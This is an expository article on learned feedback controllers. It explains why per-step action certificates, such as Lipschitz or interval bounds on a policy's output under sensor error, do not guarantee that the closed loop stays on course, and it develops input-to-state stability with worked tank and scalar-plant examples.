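# Per-step action certificates and closed-loop disturbance guarantees for learned controllers

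## The controller, the plant and the two guarantees

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures a physical process at regular intervals and adjusts it in response. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Engineers have traditionally written the rule that links measurement to adjustment by hand, as a formula with a few tuned numbers. In a learned controller, a neural network trained on data replaces the formula.

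Neural networks can react sharply to small changes in their input, so researchers have developed ways to prove that a particular network does not. For a controller, such a proof bounds how far the action can change when a sensor reading is slightly wrong. People sometimes mistake this for another guarantee that control engineers prove, which bounds how far the physical process can stray from its intended course under disturbances.

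### A water tank under a learned controller

In *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023) trained a neural network to control two small water tanks, one mounted above the other. A pump lifts water into the upper tank. The water drains through a hole into the lower tank, and from there into a container. Every two seconds, the network sets the pump's voltage to try to keep the lower tank's water level at a chosen height, called the set-point.

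The controller was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in an environment, usually simulated, and receives a number called the reward for each action. A training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward over time. For the tank, the reward was minus the squared distance between the level and the set-point.

The tanks, pump and pipes form the *plant*, the physical process under control. Its *state*, written x, is the set of numbers that determine how the plant will behave next, which here are the two water levels. The controller has no direct access to the state and works from an *observation*, written y. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), from the same group, explains that the observations on the real apparatus are noisy sensor voltages proportional to the levels. The *policy* is the function that turns an observation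 into an *action*, written u, which here is the pump voltage. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, treats "policy" and "feedback controller" as synonyms. Connecting the policy to the plant forms the *closed loop*, in which each action changes the water level and the sensors then measure the new level.

Tanks are a common test case, and the four-tank version is a well-known benchmark for reinforcement learning, according to *TalkToAgent* (2025). The task also exists in industry. The automation company Yokogawa (2022) reported that its reinforcement-learning controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 840 hours. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that changes in the weather disturbed the liquid level in the column, and that operators had been adjusting two valves by hand to hold it steady.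 The trade magazine PROCESS Worldwide later reported that, after a field test of almost a year, the plant's owner had agreed to adopt the controller officially.

### Where disturbances enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks for reinforcement learning, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop. At the sensor, an error d is added to the true state x, so the policy observes y = x + d. At the actuator, the plant receives a different action from the one the policy chose, for instance because a worn pump delivers less water than its voltage should produce. The third place is the plant itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by opening a switch that let water run out of the upper tank straight into the container, a leak that the simulated training had not included.

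A sensor error affects the water level only through the policy, so the policy determines how much the error affects the pump. A leak changes the level directly. A proof about the policy's sensitivity to its input therefore covers sensor errors but not leaks or worn pumps.

Both kinds of guarantee assume a *bounded worst-case disturbance*, meaning that the sensor error may take any value of size at most ε at every step. The error may be random, constant, or chosen by an adversary who knows both the policy and the plant. A guarantee has to hold for every sequence of errors within the bound, which random testing cannot establish. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) compares random and designed errors on a simulated cart that balances a pole. One million steps of random sensor error tilted the pole by at most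 5.2 units (the paper normalises its angles). A designed sequence of 2,500 errors, under the same size limit, tilted it by 31.4 units because it excited a resonance of the closed loop.

### Two guarantees

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change that the function allows. For a policy π it is the smallest number L for which

|π(y₁) − π(y₂)| ≤ L |y₁ − y₂|

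holds for all pairs of observations. Take a single tank with a base of one square metre, and let the action be the pump's flow in litres per second. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 litre per second per centimetre, and the level sensor is wrong by at most 1 cm, then the flow differs by at most 0.1 litre per second from the flow the policy would have set on a correct reading.

That last statement is a *per-step action certificate*. In general form it is a proof that

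|π(x + d) − π(x)| ≤ η for every state x in some region and every d of size at most ε.

A known Lipschitz constant L gives η = Lε, and other methods bound η directly. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), for example, reports a figure of this kind, "certified action stability", for policies that steer several agents at once, but presents it only as a check on smoothness.

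A *trajectory guarantee* is a proof about the plant's state over time. Write x°(t) for the intended course, for instance the level that stays at the set-point. The guarantee is a number B such that

|x(t) − x°(t)| ≤ B at every time t, for every allowed sequence of disturbances.

Input-to-state stability, a standard notion of this type, also requires the effect of the starting state to fade.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) gives a guarantee of each kind for the same family of neural controllers. The bound on the controller's sensitivity depends only on the controller's own parameters, so one can compute it without knowing the plant. The proof that the closed loop settles to rest also requires the matrices that describe the plant. An engineer who moved the controller to another plant could keep the sensitivity bound but would have to redo the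 closed-loop proof.

### The mistaken inference

The certificate does not by itself guarantee that the plant will stay close to its intended course. The mistaken argument is roughly that, because the certificate holds at every state in its region, the plant gets nearly the right action at every moment it spends there and so must stay close to that course.

The trouble is in "nearly right". The certificate compares two actions at the same true state: the one the policy takes on the wrong reading, and the one it would have taken on the correct reading. The intended course involves a different state once the plant has drifted at all. The gap between the actual action and the action on the intended course has two parts:

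π(x + d) − π(x°) = [π(x + d) − π(x)] + [π(x) − π(x°)].

The certificate bounds the first bracket by η. The Lipschitz constant limits the second to L|x − x°|, but using that limit requires a bound on the drift |x − x°|, which is the quantity we are trying to bound. A small second bracket isn't always desirable, because the policy has to change its action to correct a drift in the level.

In the tank, flow errors within the certificate's limit can add up to a large error in level. If the certificate limits the pump's flow error to 0.1 litre per second, and an error of that size persists uncorrected in one direction, the tank holds 360 litres too much after an hour. On a base of one square metre, the level is then 36 cm too high, even though the certificate held at all 1,800 two-second steps.

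The plant itself is one thing that may correct the error. Water drains from each laboratory tank through a hole, and it drains faster when the level is higher. With the parameters in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, a steady 2 volts at the pump holds the upper tank at about 8.1 cm. A lasting error of 0.1 volt raises the level to about 9.0 cm, where the stronger outflow balances the extra inflow. If a second pump drained the tank at a fixed rate instead of the hole, the same error would raise the level by 43 cm in an hour, unless the tank overflowed first.

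The policy might also stop errors from accumulating, but the certificate does not show whether it will. In the one-square-metre tank with a fixed outflow, for example, two policies can both have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 litre per second per centimetre and satisfy the same certificate. The first lowers the inflow by 0.1 litre per second for each centimetre that the reading rises. If the sensor reads 1 cm low, the level climbs by 1 cm, until the reading matches the set-point and the inflow balances the outflow again, so the error adds 10 litres in total. The second policy's inflow zigzags as the reading rises, repeating every 2 cm and ranging from 0.05 litre per second below the balancing flow to 0.05 above it. Every level is within 1 cm of a peak of the zigzag, so an adversary who can shift the reading by 1 cm can keep the inflow at its peak however high the water stands, and the tank gains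 180 litres an hour.

Training can produce a policy that fails to correct lasting errors. Zhang and colleagues wanted their network to remove such errors, so they added the running sum of past level errors to its inputs, a standard control technique called integral action. Training on a single simulated plant produced a network whose output did not depend on the sum. Training on many simulated plants with different parameters fixed this, and the resulting controllers brought the real tank back to its set-point with the leak open. A sensitivity bound would not have exposed the failed network, because an output that ignores an input has a Lipschitz constant of zero with respect to it. On that measure, the failed network scores better than the working ones. Tightening the bound can also worsen closed-loop performance, as *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*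 (2024) reports for very small Lipschitz bounds.

Control theorists already know this. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, write that a static input-output guarantee for a learned controller "may not result in robust closed-loop performance" and must be combined with notions from robust control. A static guarantee concerns the controller as a function, with no plant attached. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the tools having been built mainly for image classifiers. A controller's output helps determine its next input, which is not true of a classifier. The same caution appears in work on learned observers, programs that estimate a plant's state from its measurements. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) states that its certified comparison at one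 state "does not by itself yield a multi-step error bound", and obtains such a bound only by adding conditions that must hold at every step.

Good training results do not provide the missing proof either. Wang and colleagues note that many policies earn a perfect reward over the length of a training run but become unstable when the simulation runs longer. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant, as "none intrinsic".

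### The scalar plant

The smallest plant that shows all of these effects has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

u(t) = −k (x(t) + d(t))

Here x is the deviation from the set-point and u the deviation from the action that would hold the plant there, so the intended course is x = 0. The scale of u is such that one unit of action moves the state by one unit in one step. An actuator error simply adds to u, which has the same effect as a plant disturbance, and w can stand for both. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop:

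x(t+1) = (a − k) x(t) − k d(t) + w(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the one-square-metre tank |
|---|---|---|
| t | number of the time step | one step lasts 2 seconds |
| x | state | level above or below the set-point, in cm |
| d | sensor error, of size at most ε | ε = 1 cm |
| y | observation, x + d | level as the sensor reports it |
| u | action | extra pump flow, as cm of level per step |
| w | plant disturbance | a leak, or water from elsewhere |
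| k | feedback slope, the strength of the policy's response | 0.02 |
| a | plant growth factor | 1 with a fixed outflow |

The growth factor a is the number by which a deviation in the plant is multiplied at each step without intervention. If a is below 1, the deviation shrinks by itself, as in a tank that drains through a hole. For the upper laboratory tank near 8.1 cm, a is about 0.97 per two-second step. If a is 1, the deviation stays and later errors add to it. If a is above 1, the deviation grows, like the lean of a pole balanced on its end.

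The Lipschitz constant of this policy is |k|, so for positive k the per-step action certificate is η = kε. In the tank, η is 0.02 cm of level per step, which corresponds to the 0.1 litre per second given earlier. The certificate does not depend on a, even though how the state evolves depends on a − k.

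## What a bound on the action says

For the scalar plant's linear policy, the per-step action certificate is η = kε, which takes one multiplication to compute. A neural network can have thousands of weights and no single slope, so its certificate takes more computation, and what the certificate covers depends on the method.

### The statement in full

A per-step action certificate for a policy π at a state x has the form

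π(x + d) ∈ U(x) for every d of size at most ε.

The certificate specifies a set of actions U(x), for example all pump voltages between 1.9 and 2.1. The bound |π(x + d) − π(x)| ≤ η is the case where U(x) is the set of actions within η of π(x).

A certificate can hold at one state or at every state in a region, and many published certificates hold only at individual states. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) computes a separate bound for each state the policy visits in a simulated run, so its bounds cover only those states, however long the run. To cover a region, an engineer can divide it into small boxes, enlarge each box by ε on every side and bound the policy's output over the enlarged box. The actions on the correct and the wrong reading both lie in that output range, so they differ by at most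 its width.

A running controller receives the observation y but not the true state x. It can still use a certificate, because if y is within ε of x, then x is within ε of y. Bounds on the policy's output for inputs within ε of y therefore include the action it would have taken at x. The method in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) relies on this symmetry.

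With several sensors, the "size" of an error also needs a definition. Zhang, Chen and colleagues let every reading be wrong by up to ε, after rescaling the readings to comparable units. Other work limits the Euclidean length of the whole error vector. A certificate for Euclidean errors up to 0.1 doesn't cover a hundred sensors that are each wrong by 0.1, because that error vector has length 1. Everett and colleagues give each input its own limit, since a robot's inputs may include positions, angles and torques, whose measurement errors can be very different.

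### Computing the bound for a small network

The usual building block of these networks is the ReLU, the function relu(z) = max(0, z). Two of them make a small but realistic policy:

u = 1 − relu(y + 1) + relu(y − 1).

When y is below −1, both ReLUs output 0 and u = 1. Between −1 and 1, only the first is active, and u = −y. Above 1, both are active, their slopes cancel, and u stays at −1. This is the linear policy with slope k = 1 and an actuator limited to ±1.

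The simplest certificate comes from the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is hard for a large network, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. Here, the first layer turns y into y + 1 and y − 1, which each change as much as y does, so its constant is 1. A ReLU also has constant 1. The output layer subtracts one input from the other, so its output can change by 2 when each input changes by 1, and its constant is 2. The product is 2, twice the network's true constant of 1. The bound is loose because the output layer reaches its worst case only if one ReLU rises while the other falls, and here both rise with y.

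*Interval bound propagation* carries a range of values through the network instead of a single number. If y lies between 0.3 and 0.7 (0.5 ± 0.2), then y + 1 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and so does its ReLU. Since y − 1 is negative throughout this range, its ReLU is 0. The output therefore lies between 1 − 1.7 = −0.7 and 1 − 1.3 = −0.3, which is exactly the true range.

For y in 1 ± 0.2, the same procedure gives a looser bound. The first ReLU lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between 0 and 0.2, so the output lies between 1 − 2.2 + 0 = −1.2 and 1 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. The true range is −1 to −0.8. The computed range is wider because interval arithmetic ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same y. Its lower end, for example, combines the first ReLU at its largest, which needs y = 1.2, with the second at 0, which needs y to be at most 1.

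*Convex relaxation* keeps some of that information. The version that Everett and colleagues use bounds a ReLU between two parallel lines when its input could be positive or negative. For inputs z from −0.2 to 0.2, the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.1. Substituting z = y − 1 puts the policy's output between −0.5y − 0.5 and −0.5y − 0.4. For y from 0.8 to 1.2, the output therefore lies between −1.1 and −0.8.

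| Bound on u | y in 0.5 ± 0.2 | y in 1 ± 0.2 | y in 2 ± 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | −0.7 to −0.3 | −1 to −0.8 | −1 |
| Product of layer constants | −0.9 to −0.1 | −1.4 to −0.6 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| Intervals | −0.7 to −0.3 | −1.2 to −0.6 | −1.4 to −0.6 |
| Relaxation with two lines | −0.7 to −0.3 | −1.1 to −0.8 | −1 |

In the last column, the actuator is at its limit and no allowed error changes the action, but the interval method still gives a possible change of 0.4. This certificate is true but loose, so failing to obtain a tight certificate doesn't show that a policy is fragile.

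A tighter relaxation describes the undecided ReLU by all three sides of the triangle that encloses its graph and solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. On this network, its bounds are exact in all three columns. Everett and colleagues consider the linear program too slow for choosing actions in real time, and exact bounds even harder to compute, because the general problem is NP-complete and so no known method solves every case quickly. Intervals need the least computation, about twice as much as evaluating the network once, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues. They chose a mixture of intervals and linear bounds, which is a few times slower than evaluating the network but considerably tighter than intervals alone.

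If the policy is smooth, its slope at the current state gives another local bound. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies the removal of weights from policy networks, derives

|π(x + d) − π(x)| ≤ |J(x)| |d| + ½ β |d|²,

where J(x) is the slope at x and β limits how fast the slope can change. For the smooth policy u = −tanh(y) at y = 2, an error of 0.2 gives a bound of about 0.03. The true change is at most about 0.02, and the global Lipschitz constant of 1 would only give 0.2. The two-ReLU policy has corners, where the slope jumps, so no finite β exists for it. At y = 1.1 its slope is zero, but a reading that is 0.2 too low still changes the action by 0.1.

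For a policy that draws its action at random from a distribution, a certificate can bound the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. If the policy adds normally distributed noise to a computed mean, and a sensor error moves that mean by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the formula in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* limits the change in the probability of any set of actions to about 4 percentage points.

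### Policies that choose from a list

A policy that switches a pump on or off cannot change its action slightly, so its certificate is a *radius*, a size of sensor error below which the action stays the same. If the pump switches off when the reading rises above 30 cm, the radius is 5 cm at a true level of 35 cm and only 0.2 cm at 30.2 cm.

*CROP* (Certifying Robust Policies; Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes such radii for policies trained by Q-learning. In Q-learning, a network estimates the *value* of each available action, which is the total future reward expected after taking it, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. CROP first smooths these values by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times and averaging the network's outputs. A small sensor error shifts the cloud of noisy observations only slightly, so the old and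 new clouds overlap heavily and the averages can't change much.

To turn this into a radius, Wu and colleagues rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1. If q₁ is the smoothed value of the best action and q₂ that of the runner-up, the action stays the same for every error of Euclidean length up to

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. On that scale, an error of length |d| can lower the best action's score by at most |d|/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount, so the two scores can't be equal while |d| < r. With σ = 0.1 and values of 0.8 and 0.6, the radius is about 0.03. A larger σ makes the values steadier but also tends to bring them closer together, so it doesn't always increase the radius.

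The certificate applies to the smoothed policy, which may choose different actions from the original network. It holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the averages come from a finite sample. CROP estimates the range used for rescaling from a set of sample states and clips any output outside it. In the video game Pong, Wu and colleagues found that the radius rose and fell periodically during play, so the policy was alternately more and less sensitive.

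Relaxation can also certify discrete actions, by proving that no allowed error makes another action's value exceed that of the best one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255 of the brightness range. When they trained policies with relaxation bounds, they could certify every action during play in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They could not certify any actions of the policies they trained by searching for harmful errors instead, although one of these policies kept a perfect score in Pong under attack. The bounds were probably too loose for networks that had not been trained to keep them tight.

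On a plant whose state varies continuously, no useful discrete policy can have a radius of at least ε everywhere. Unless the policy always takes the same action, there is a boundary between two actions, and just beside it an arbitrarily small error is enough to switch the action.

### Choosing an action by its worst case

Everett and colleagues instead use output bounds to choose actions. Their method, CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL), computes a lower bound on each action's value over all the states compatible with the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

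Suppose a controller can open a valve or leave it shut. At the observed reading, the network's estimated value is 8 for opening the valve and 6 for leaving it shut, so ordinary Q-learning opens it. Over all states within ε of that reading, the estimate lies between 2 and 10 for opening and between 5 and 7 for leaving it shut. CARRL chooses the action with the higher lower bound, so it leaves the valve shut.

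CARRL also produces a certificate, but it bounds the loss in value rather than the change in action. In the true state, no action has a value above 10 and leaving the valve shut has a value of at least 5, so its value is at most 5 below that of the best action. A slightly different reading could still make CARRL open the valve. Everett and colleagues describe a variant that penalises actions whose value varies widely over the possible states. As the penalty grows, performance stops affecting which action the variant chooses.

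CARRL accounts for the future because an action's value includes later rewards. Everett and colleagues call this a first step towards including feedback in certification. But the network only estimates this value, and they assume that training has made the estimate correct. The network also learns from uncorrupted observations, so it estimates the rewards that follow if every later reading is correct. The certificate therefore covers one wrong reading followed by correct ones, but a faulty sensor or an adversary may give a wrong reading at every step.

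### Training for smaller bounds

Engineers can train a policy so that its certificates come out tighter. One approach adds a *regulariser* to the training objective, a penalty on some unwanted property. For a policy with continuous actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues penalise

max |π(x + d) − π(x)| over all d of size at most ε,

summed over a sample of states from training.

Training must estimate this maximum repeatedly. One method searches for a harmful error, but it may miss the worst one, so its estimate can be too low. The other uses relaxation to compute an upper bound, and reducing that bound reduces the certificate. On five simulated control tasks, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report certified limits on the action change that are a few times smaller than those for ordinary training.

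For discrete actions, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use interval bounds on the value of each action. They add a penalty when the intervals of two actions overlap, because an error might then change which action has the higher value. The penalty weights the overlap by the difference between the two values, so confusing two almost equally good actions adds little to it. They object to the common name "certified defence" for such training because it provides no certificates on data the network has not seen, and a certificate for each new observation has to be computed separately.

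Another approach builds the limit into the network's layers. In *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024) use layers in which each unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a weighted sum. The weights are fixed, positive and add up to at most 1. If no input to a layer changes by more than ε, no output does either, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever offsets it learns.

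The network gives every action a score, and an error of size ε can lower the best score by at most ε and raise the second-best by at most ε. The action therefore stays the same whenever the gap between the two scores is more than 2ε, which can be checked with a single evaluation of the network. However, these layers are awkward to train directly by reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network and then teach the restricted one to imitate it while widening the gaps.

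A policy that always takes the same action has the smallest bound, so the training objective has to balance the penalty against the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues chose the penalty's weight for one of their algorithms by trying six values between 0.003 and 1. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the weight during training. They set a minimum for performance under the worst allowed errors, then raise the weight when the policy falls short and lower it when the policy meets the minimum. They also show that three existing regularisers, including those of Zhang, Chen and colleagues and of Oikarinen and colleagues, fit into one family of bounds. This result supports adding a penalty on action changes to the other methods, a combination that had already worked well in experiments.

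The minimum that Andam and colleagues set applies to reward. Some other papers, including *CROP* and *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), certify reward directly. A bound on total reward does not bound the action or, in general, the plant's distance from its course.

### What the statement leaves out

Like the linear policy's certificate, the bounds for the two-ReLU policy don't depend on the plant growth factor a. For example, if the scalar plant starts at x = 6 with a sensor error of at most 0.2 and no plant disturbance, every possible reading is far above 1. The action is therefore −1 whatever the error, and the certified change is zero.

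With a = 0.5, the state moves from 6 to 2 and then to 0. With a = 1.2, it moves from 6 to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 and keeps growing. This would happen even with a perfect sensor, because the actuator is too weak to bring the state back. The certificate is the same in both cases and is as tight as possible.

A per-step action certificate doesn't identify the states that the disturbed plant will reach. Certificates computed along an undisturbed run no longer apply if errors push the plant onto other states. A certificate for a whole region remains valid for longer, but only while the plant stays in the region, and showing that it does requires a separate proof about the closed loop. A global Lipschitz bound holds at every state, so it gives no information about which states the plant will reach.

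There is one exception, for discrete actions. Suppose sensor errors are the only disturbance, and the certificates prove that these errors can't change the action at any state along an undisturbed run. Then the first action is the same as in that run, so the plant reaches the same second state, where the action is again the same, and so on to the end. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use this argument for Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested. A policy with continuous actions generally can't meet this condition, because wherever its slope is nonzero, a small sensor error changes the action.

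Finally, the certificate has no time index, so finding the effect of a sequence of changed actions requires tracking the plant's state through the sequence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that this soon becomes impractical, even with discrete actions. If two actions remain possible at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences to check.

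## What a bound on the trajectory says

Proving a trajectory guarantee requires tracking the effect of each disturbance through all the later steps. For the scalar plant, this takes a few lines of algebra. Nonlinear plants and policies need a more general kind of bound, which control theorists call input-to-state stability.

### The bound for the scalar plant

Write p = a − k, and let v(t) = −k d(t) + w(t) be the combined push from the sensor error and the plant disturbance at step t. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = p x(t) + v(t). Applying this equation repeatedly gives

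x(1) = p x(0) + v(0)

x(2) = p² x(0) + p v(0) + v(1)

x(t) = pᵗ x(0) + pᵗ⁻¹ v(0) + … + p v(t−2) + v(t−1).

If |p| is below 1, the effect of each push shrinks by the factor |p| at every later step. Let W be the largest allowed size of the plant disturbance. No push is larger than |k|ε + W, and the sum 1 + |p| + |p|² + … equals 1/(1−|p|), so

|x(t)| ≤ |p|ᵗ |x(0)| + [|k|/(1−|p|)] ε + [1/(1−|p|)] W.

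The first term is the effect of the starting state, and it fades over time. The other two terms bound the deviation that can persist. Their coefficients, |k|/(1−|p|) for sensor error and 1/(1−|p|) for plant disturbance, are the loop's *disturbance gains*. In the one-square-metre tank, these gains are 1 and 50.

These gains are exact, because an adversary can bring the state as close to the limit as they like. They push in the same direction at every step if p is positive and reverse direction at every step if p is negative, so all the terms of the sum have the same sign. When |p| is 1 or more, the effect of a push never shrinks, and no finite gain exists.

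The product |k|ε in the second term is the per-step action certificate η. The bound also includes the factor 1/(1−|p|), which depends on the plant.

For a linear plant with several state variables, powers of a matrix replace powers of p. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* gives the corresponding formula for continuous time, with an integral instead of a sum. For linear loops in both cases, the gain is finite whenever the loop settles to rest without disturbances.

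### Input-to-state stability

Eduardo Sontag, a mathematician, introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989 to extend this kind of bound to nonlinear systems. For a disturbance w, a discrete-time system is ISS if two functions β and γ exist such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest |w(s)| at any step s before t)

for every starting state, every disturbance sequence and every time t. The functions have to belong to certain classes, known as *comparison functions*:

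- A function of *class K* is continuous, is zero at zero and always increases. If it also grows without limit, it belongs to class K∞. The function γ must be of this kind.
- A function β(r, t) of *class KL* is of class K in r at each fixed time t, and falls to zero as t grows for each fixed r.

Since γ is continuous and zero at zero, a small disturbance can cause only a small lasting deviation, and without a disturbance there is no lasting deviation. Since β falls to zero over time, the effect of the initial state eventually dies out. The bound still allows the state to move further from equilibrium at first, because β(r, 0) can be much larger than r. Sontag (2021) notes in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* that the overshoot depends on the initial state and the long-run behaviour on the size of the input.

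For the scalar plant without sensor error, β(r, t) = |p|ᵗ r and γ(s) = s/(1−|p|). Here β is proportional to r and γ to s, but nonlinear plants often need curved functions. In the upper laboratory tank, for instance, water drains at a speed proportional to the square root of the level, so the steady level is proportional to the square of the pump voltage. Starting from 2 volts and 8.1 cm, a lasting error of 1 volt raises the level by about 10 cm, and an error of 2 volts by about 24 cm, if the tank is tall enough.

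Replacing the sum of the two terms with the larger of them changes β and γ but not which systems are ISS. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved that a continuous-time system is ISS exactly when it is stable without disturbances and has an *asymptotic gain*, a function γ that limits the lasting deviation under every bounded disturbance. Sontag calls this result surprising, since the second condition lets each disturbance have its own settling time, however long.

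ISS is a yes-or-no property, and Sontag stresses that it requires gains to exist but doesn't specify their values. A loop that deviates by a kilometre for each millimetre of disturbance can be ISS. To calculate the number B in a trajectory guarantee, an engineer needs explicit functions β and γ. If the starting state is at most R from the rest point and the disturbance never exceeds W, then the bound B = β(R, 0) + γ(W) holds at all times.

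### Proving it with a stored quantity

For a nonlinear loop, writing out the state after t steps is usually hopeless. The standard alternative is an *ISS-Lyapunov function*, which assigns to each state x a number V(x), comparable to stored energy. It must satisfy two conditions. First, V(x) lies between two class-K∞ functions of |x|, so V is small exactly when the state is close to rest. Second, at every step,

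V(next state) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|w|),

where α is of class K∞ and σ is of class K.

The second condition makes V fall whenever the state is large enough compared with the disturbance that α(|x|) exceeds σ(|w|). The state therefore moves inwards until α(|x|) is no larger than σ(W). After that, the disturbance can raise V by at most σ(W) in one step, and V falls again whenever α(|x|) exceeds σ(W). This bounds V for all time, and since V bounds |x|, the state is bounded too.

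For the scalar plant, V(x) = |x| is enough. The next state p x + v has size at most |p||x| + |v|, so

V(next state) − V(x) ≤ −(1−|p|)|x| + |v|.

The deviation |x| falls whenever it is above |v|/(1−|p|), which gives the same gains as before without a sum over time. If no push exceeds v̄, the states with |x| ≤ v̄/(1−|p|) form an *invariant set*, which the loop never leaves once inside. Even from the edge of this set, the next |x| is at most |p|v̄/(1−|p|) + v̄, which equals v̄/(1−|p|).

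*Numerical Construction of LISS Lyapunov Functions under a Small Gain Condition* (Geiselhart and Wirth, 2018) uses a different form of the second condition, in which V has to fall only when V(x) is at least some function of the disturbance's size. This works in continuous time because the state cannot leave the region where V(x) is below that threshold without crossing the region's boundary. In discrete time, the state can jump from well inside the region to far outside it in one step, so the proof must also limit the size of that jump.

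Both the Lyapunov condition and a per-step action certificate are inequalities about a single step. But only the Lyapunov condition contains the next state, which lets an engineer apply it again at the following step.

Sontag and Wang also proved the converse, that every ISS system in continuous time has an ISS-Lyapunov function. So if an engineer fails to find one, either the loop is not ISS or the search did not include the right function. *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2002) likewise gives equivalent characterisations of ISS in discrete time.

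### Stability without disturbances

If a linear loop always returns to rest when nothing disturbs it, its state also stays bounded under a bounded disturbance, stays small under a small one, and goes to zero when the disturbance does. For loops in general, returning to rest when undisturbed guarantees none of these properties (Dashkovskiy, 2025, *Introduction to input-to-state stability*).

A tank with a limited pump is enough to show this. Take a plant with a = 1, such as the tank with a fixed outflow, and the two-ReLU policy, whose action is −y but never leaves the range from −1 to 1. With a perfect sensor, the closed loop is

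x(t+1) = x(t) − clip(x(t)) + w(t),

where clip(x) is x limited to that range. Without a disturbance, a deviation above 1 shrinks by 1 at every step, and a deviation of at most 1 disappears in a single step. The loop returns to rest from any starting state.

Now let w = 1.1 at every step, for instance because a pipe adds water faster than the controller can compensate. Starting from rest, the state goes to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3, and keeps growing by 0.1 per step. The state grows without bound under a bounded disturbance, so the loop is not ISS with respect to w. V(x) = |x| fails the Lyapunov condition because V falls by at most 1 per step, however large x is, whereas α would have to grow without limit.

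The same loop tolerates sensor error of any bounded size. With w = 0 and a sensor error d, the next state is x − clip(x + d). If the reading x + d lies between −1 and 1, the next state is exactly −d, whose size is at most ε. If the reading is above 1, the state falls by 1, but it can't end below −ε, because x was more than 1 − ε. Readings below −1 work the same way in the other direction. Therefore

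|x(t)| ≤ max(|x(0)| − t, ε).

This is an ISS bound in its "larger of the two" form, with γ(s) = s. The first entry is not strictly of class KL, but it never exceeds r²/(r + t), where r = |x(0)|, and that function is of class KL. Even a sensor error of 50 can't keep the state beyond 50 indefinitely.

A sensor error can only make the policy choose a wrong action between −1 and 1, and once |x| exceeds ε, the reading has the correct sign and the action pushes towards rest. A plant disturbance, however, can be stronger than any available action. The statement "the closed loop is ISS" is therefore incomplete without the *disturbance channel*, the place where the disturbance enters.

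Sontag gives a similar example in continuous time, where the state's rate of change is −arctan(x) + w. The correction never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant disturbance larger than that drives the state away without limit. The system still has a weaker property called integral ISS, in which the bound depends on a total of the disturbance over time instead of its largest value. The clipped loop has a similar bound. Clipping never makes a deviation larger, so disturbances whose sizes add up to 10 over all time can increase the deviation by at most 10.

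In the clipped loop, a small disturbance at least has a small lasting effect. Another of Sontag's examples loses even that. The plant, again in continuous time, is

dx/dt = x + (x² + 1) u,

and the feedback u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinear factor, which leaves dx/dt = −x. But if an actuator error w adds to u, the loop becomes

dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1) w.

With w = 1, the state goes from 0 to infinity in about 2.4 units of time. The state can also grow while the error decays to zero. If x starts at √2 and w(t) = 1/√(2t + 2), then x(t) = √(2t + 2), so by time 49 the error has fallen to 0.1 and the state has reached 10.

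Subtracting another x from the feedback keeps the state bounded under any bounded disturbance. The right-hand side becomes −2x − x³ + (x² + 1) w, and for large |x| the cubic term outweighs the disturbance term, whatever the bound on w. The new feedback has a larger Lipschitz constant, 3 instead of 2, so an engineer who compared the two feedbacks by their per-step action certificates would choose the original, which fails.

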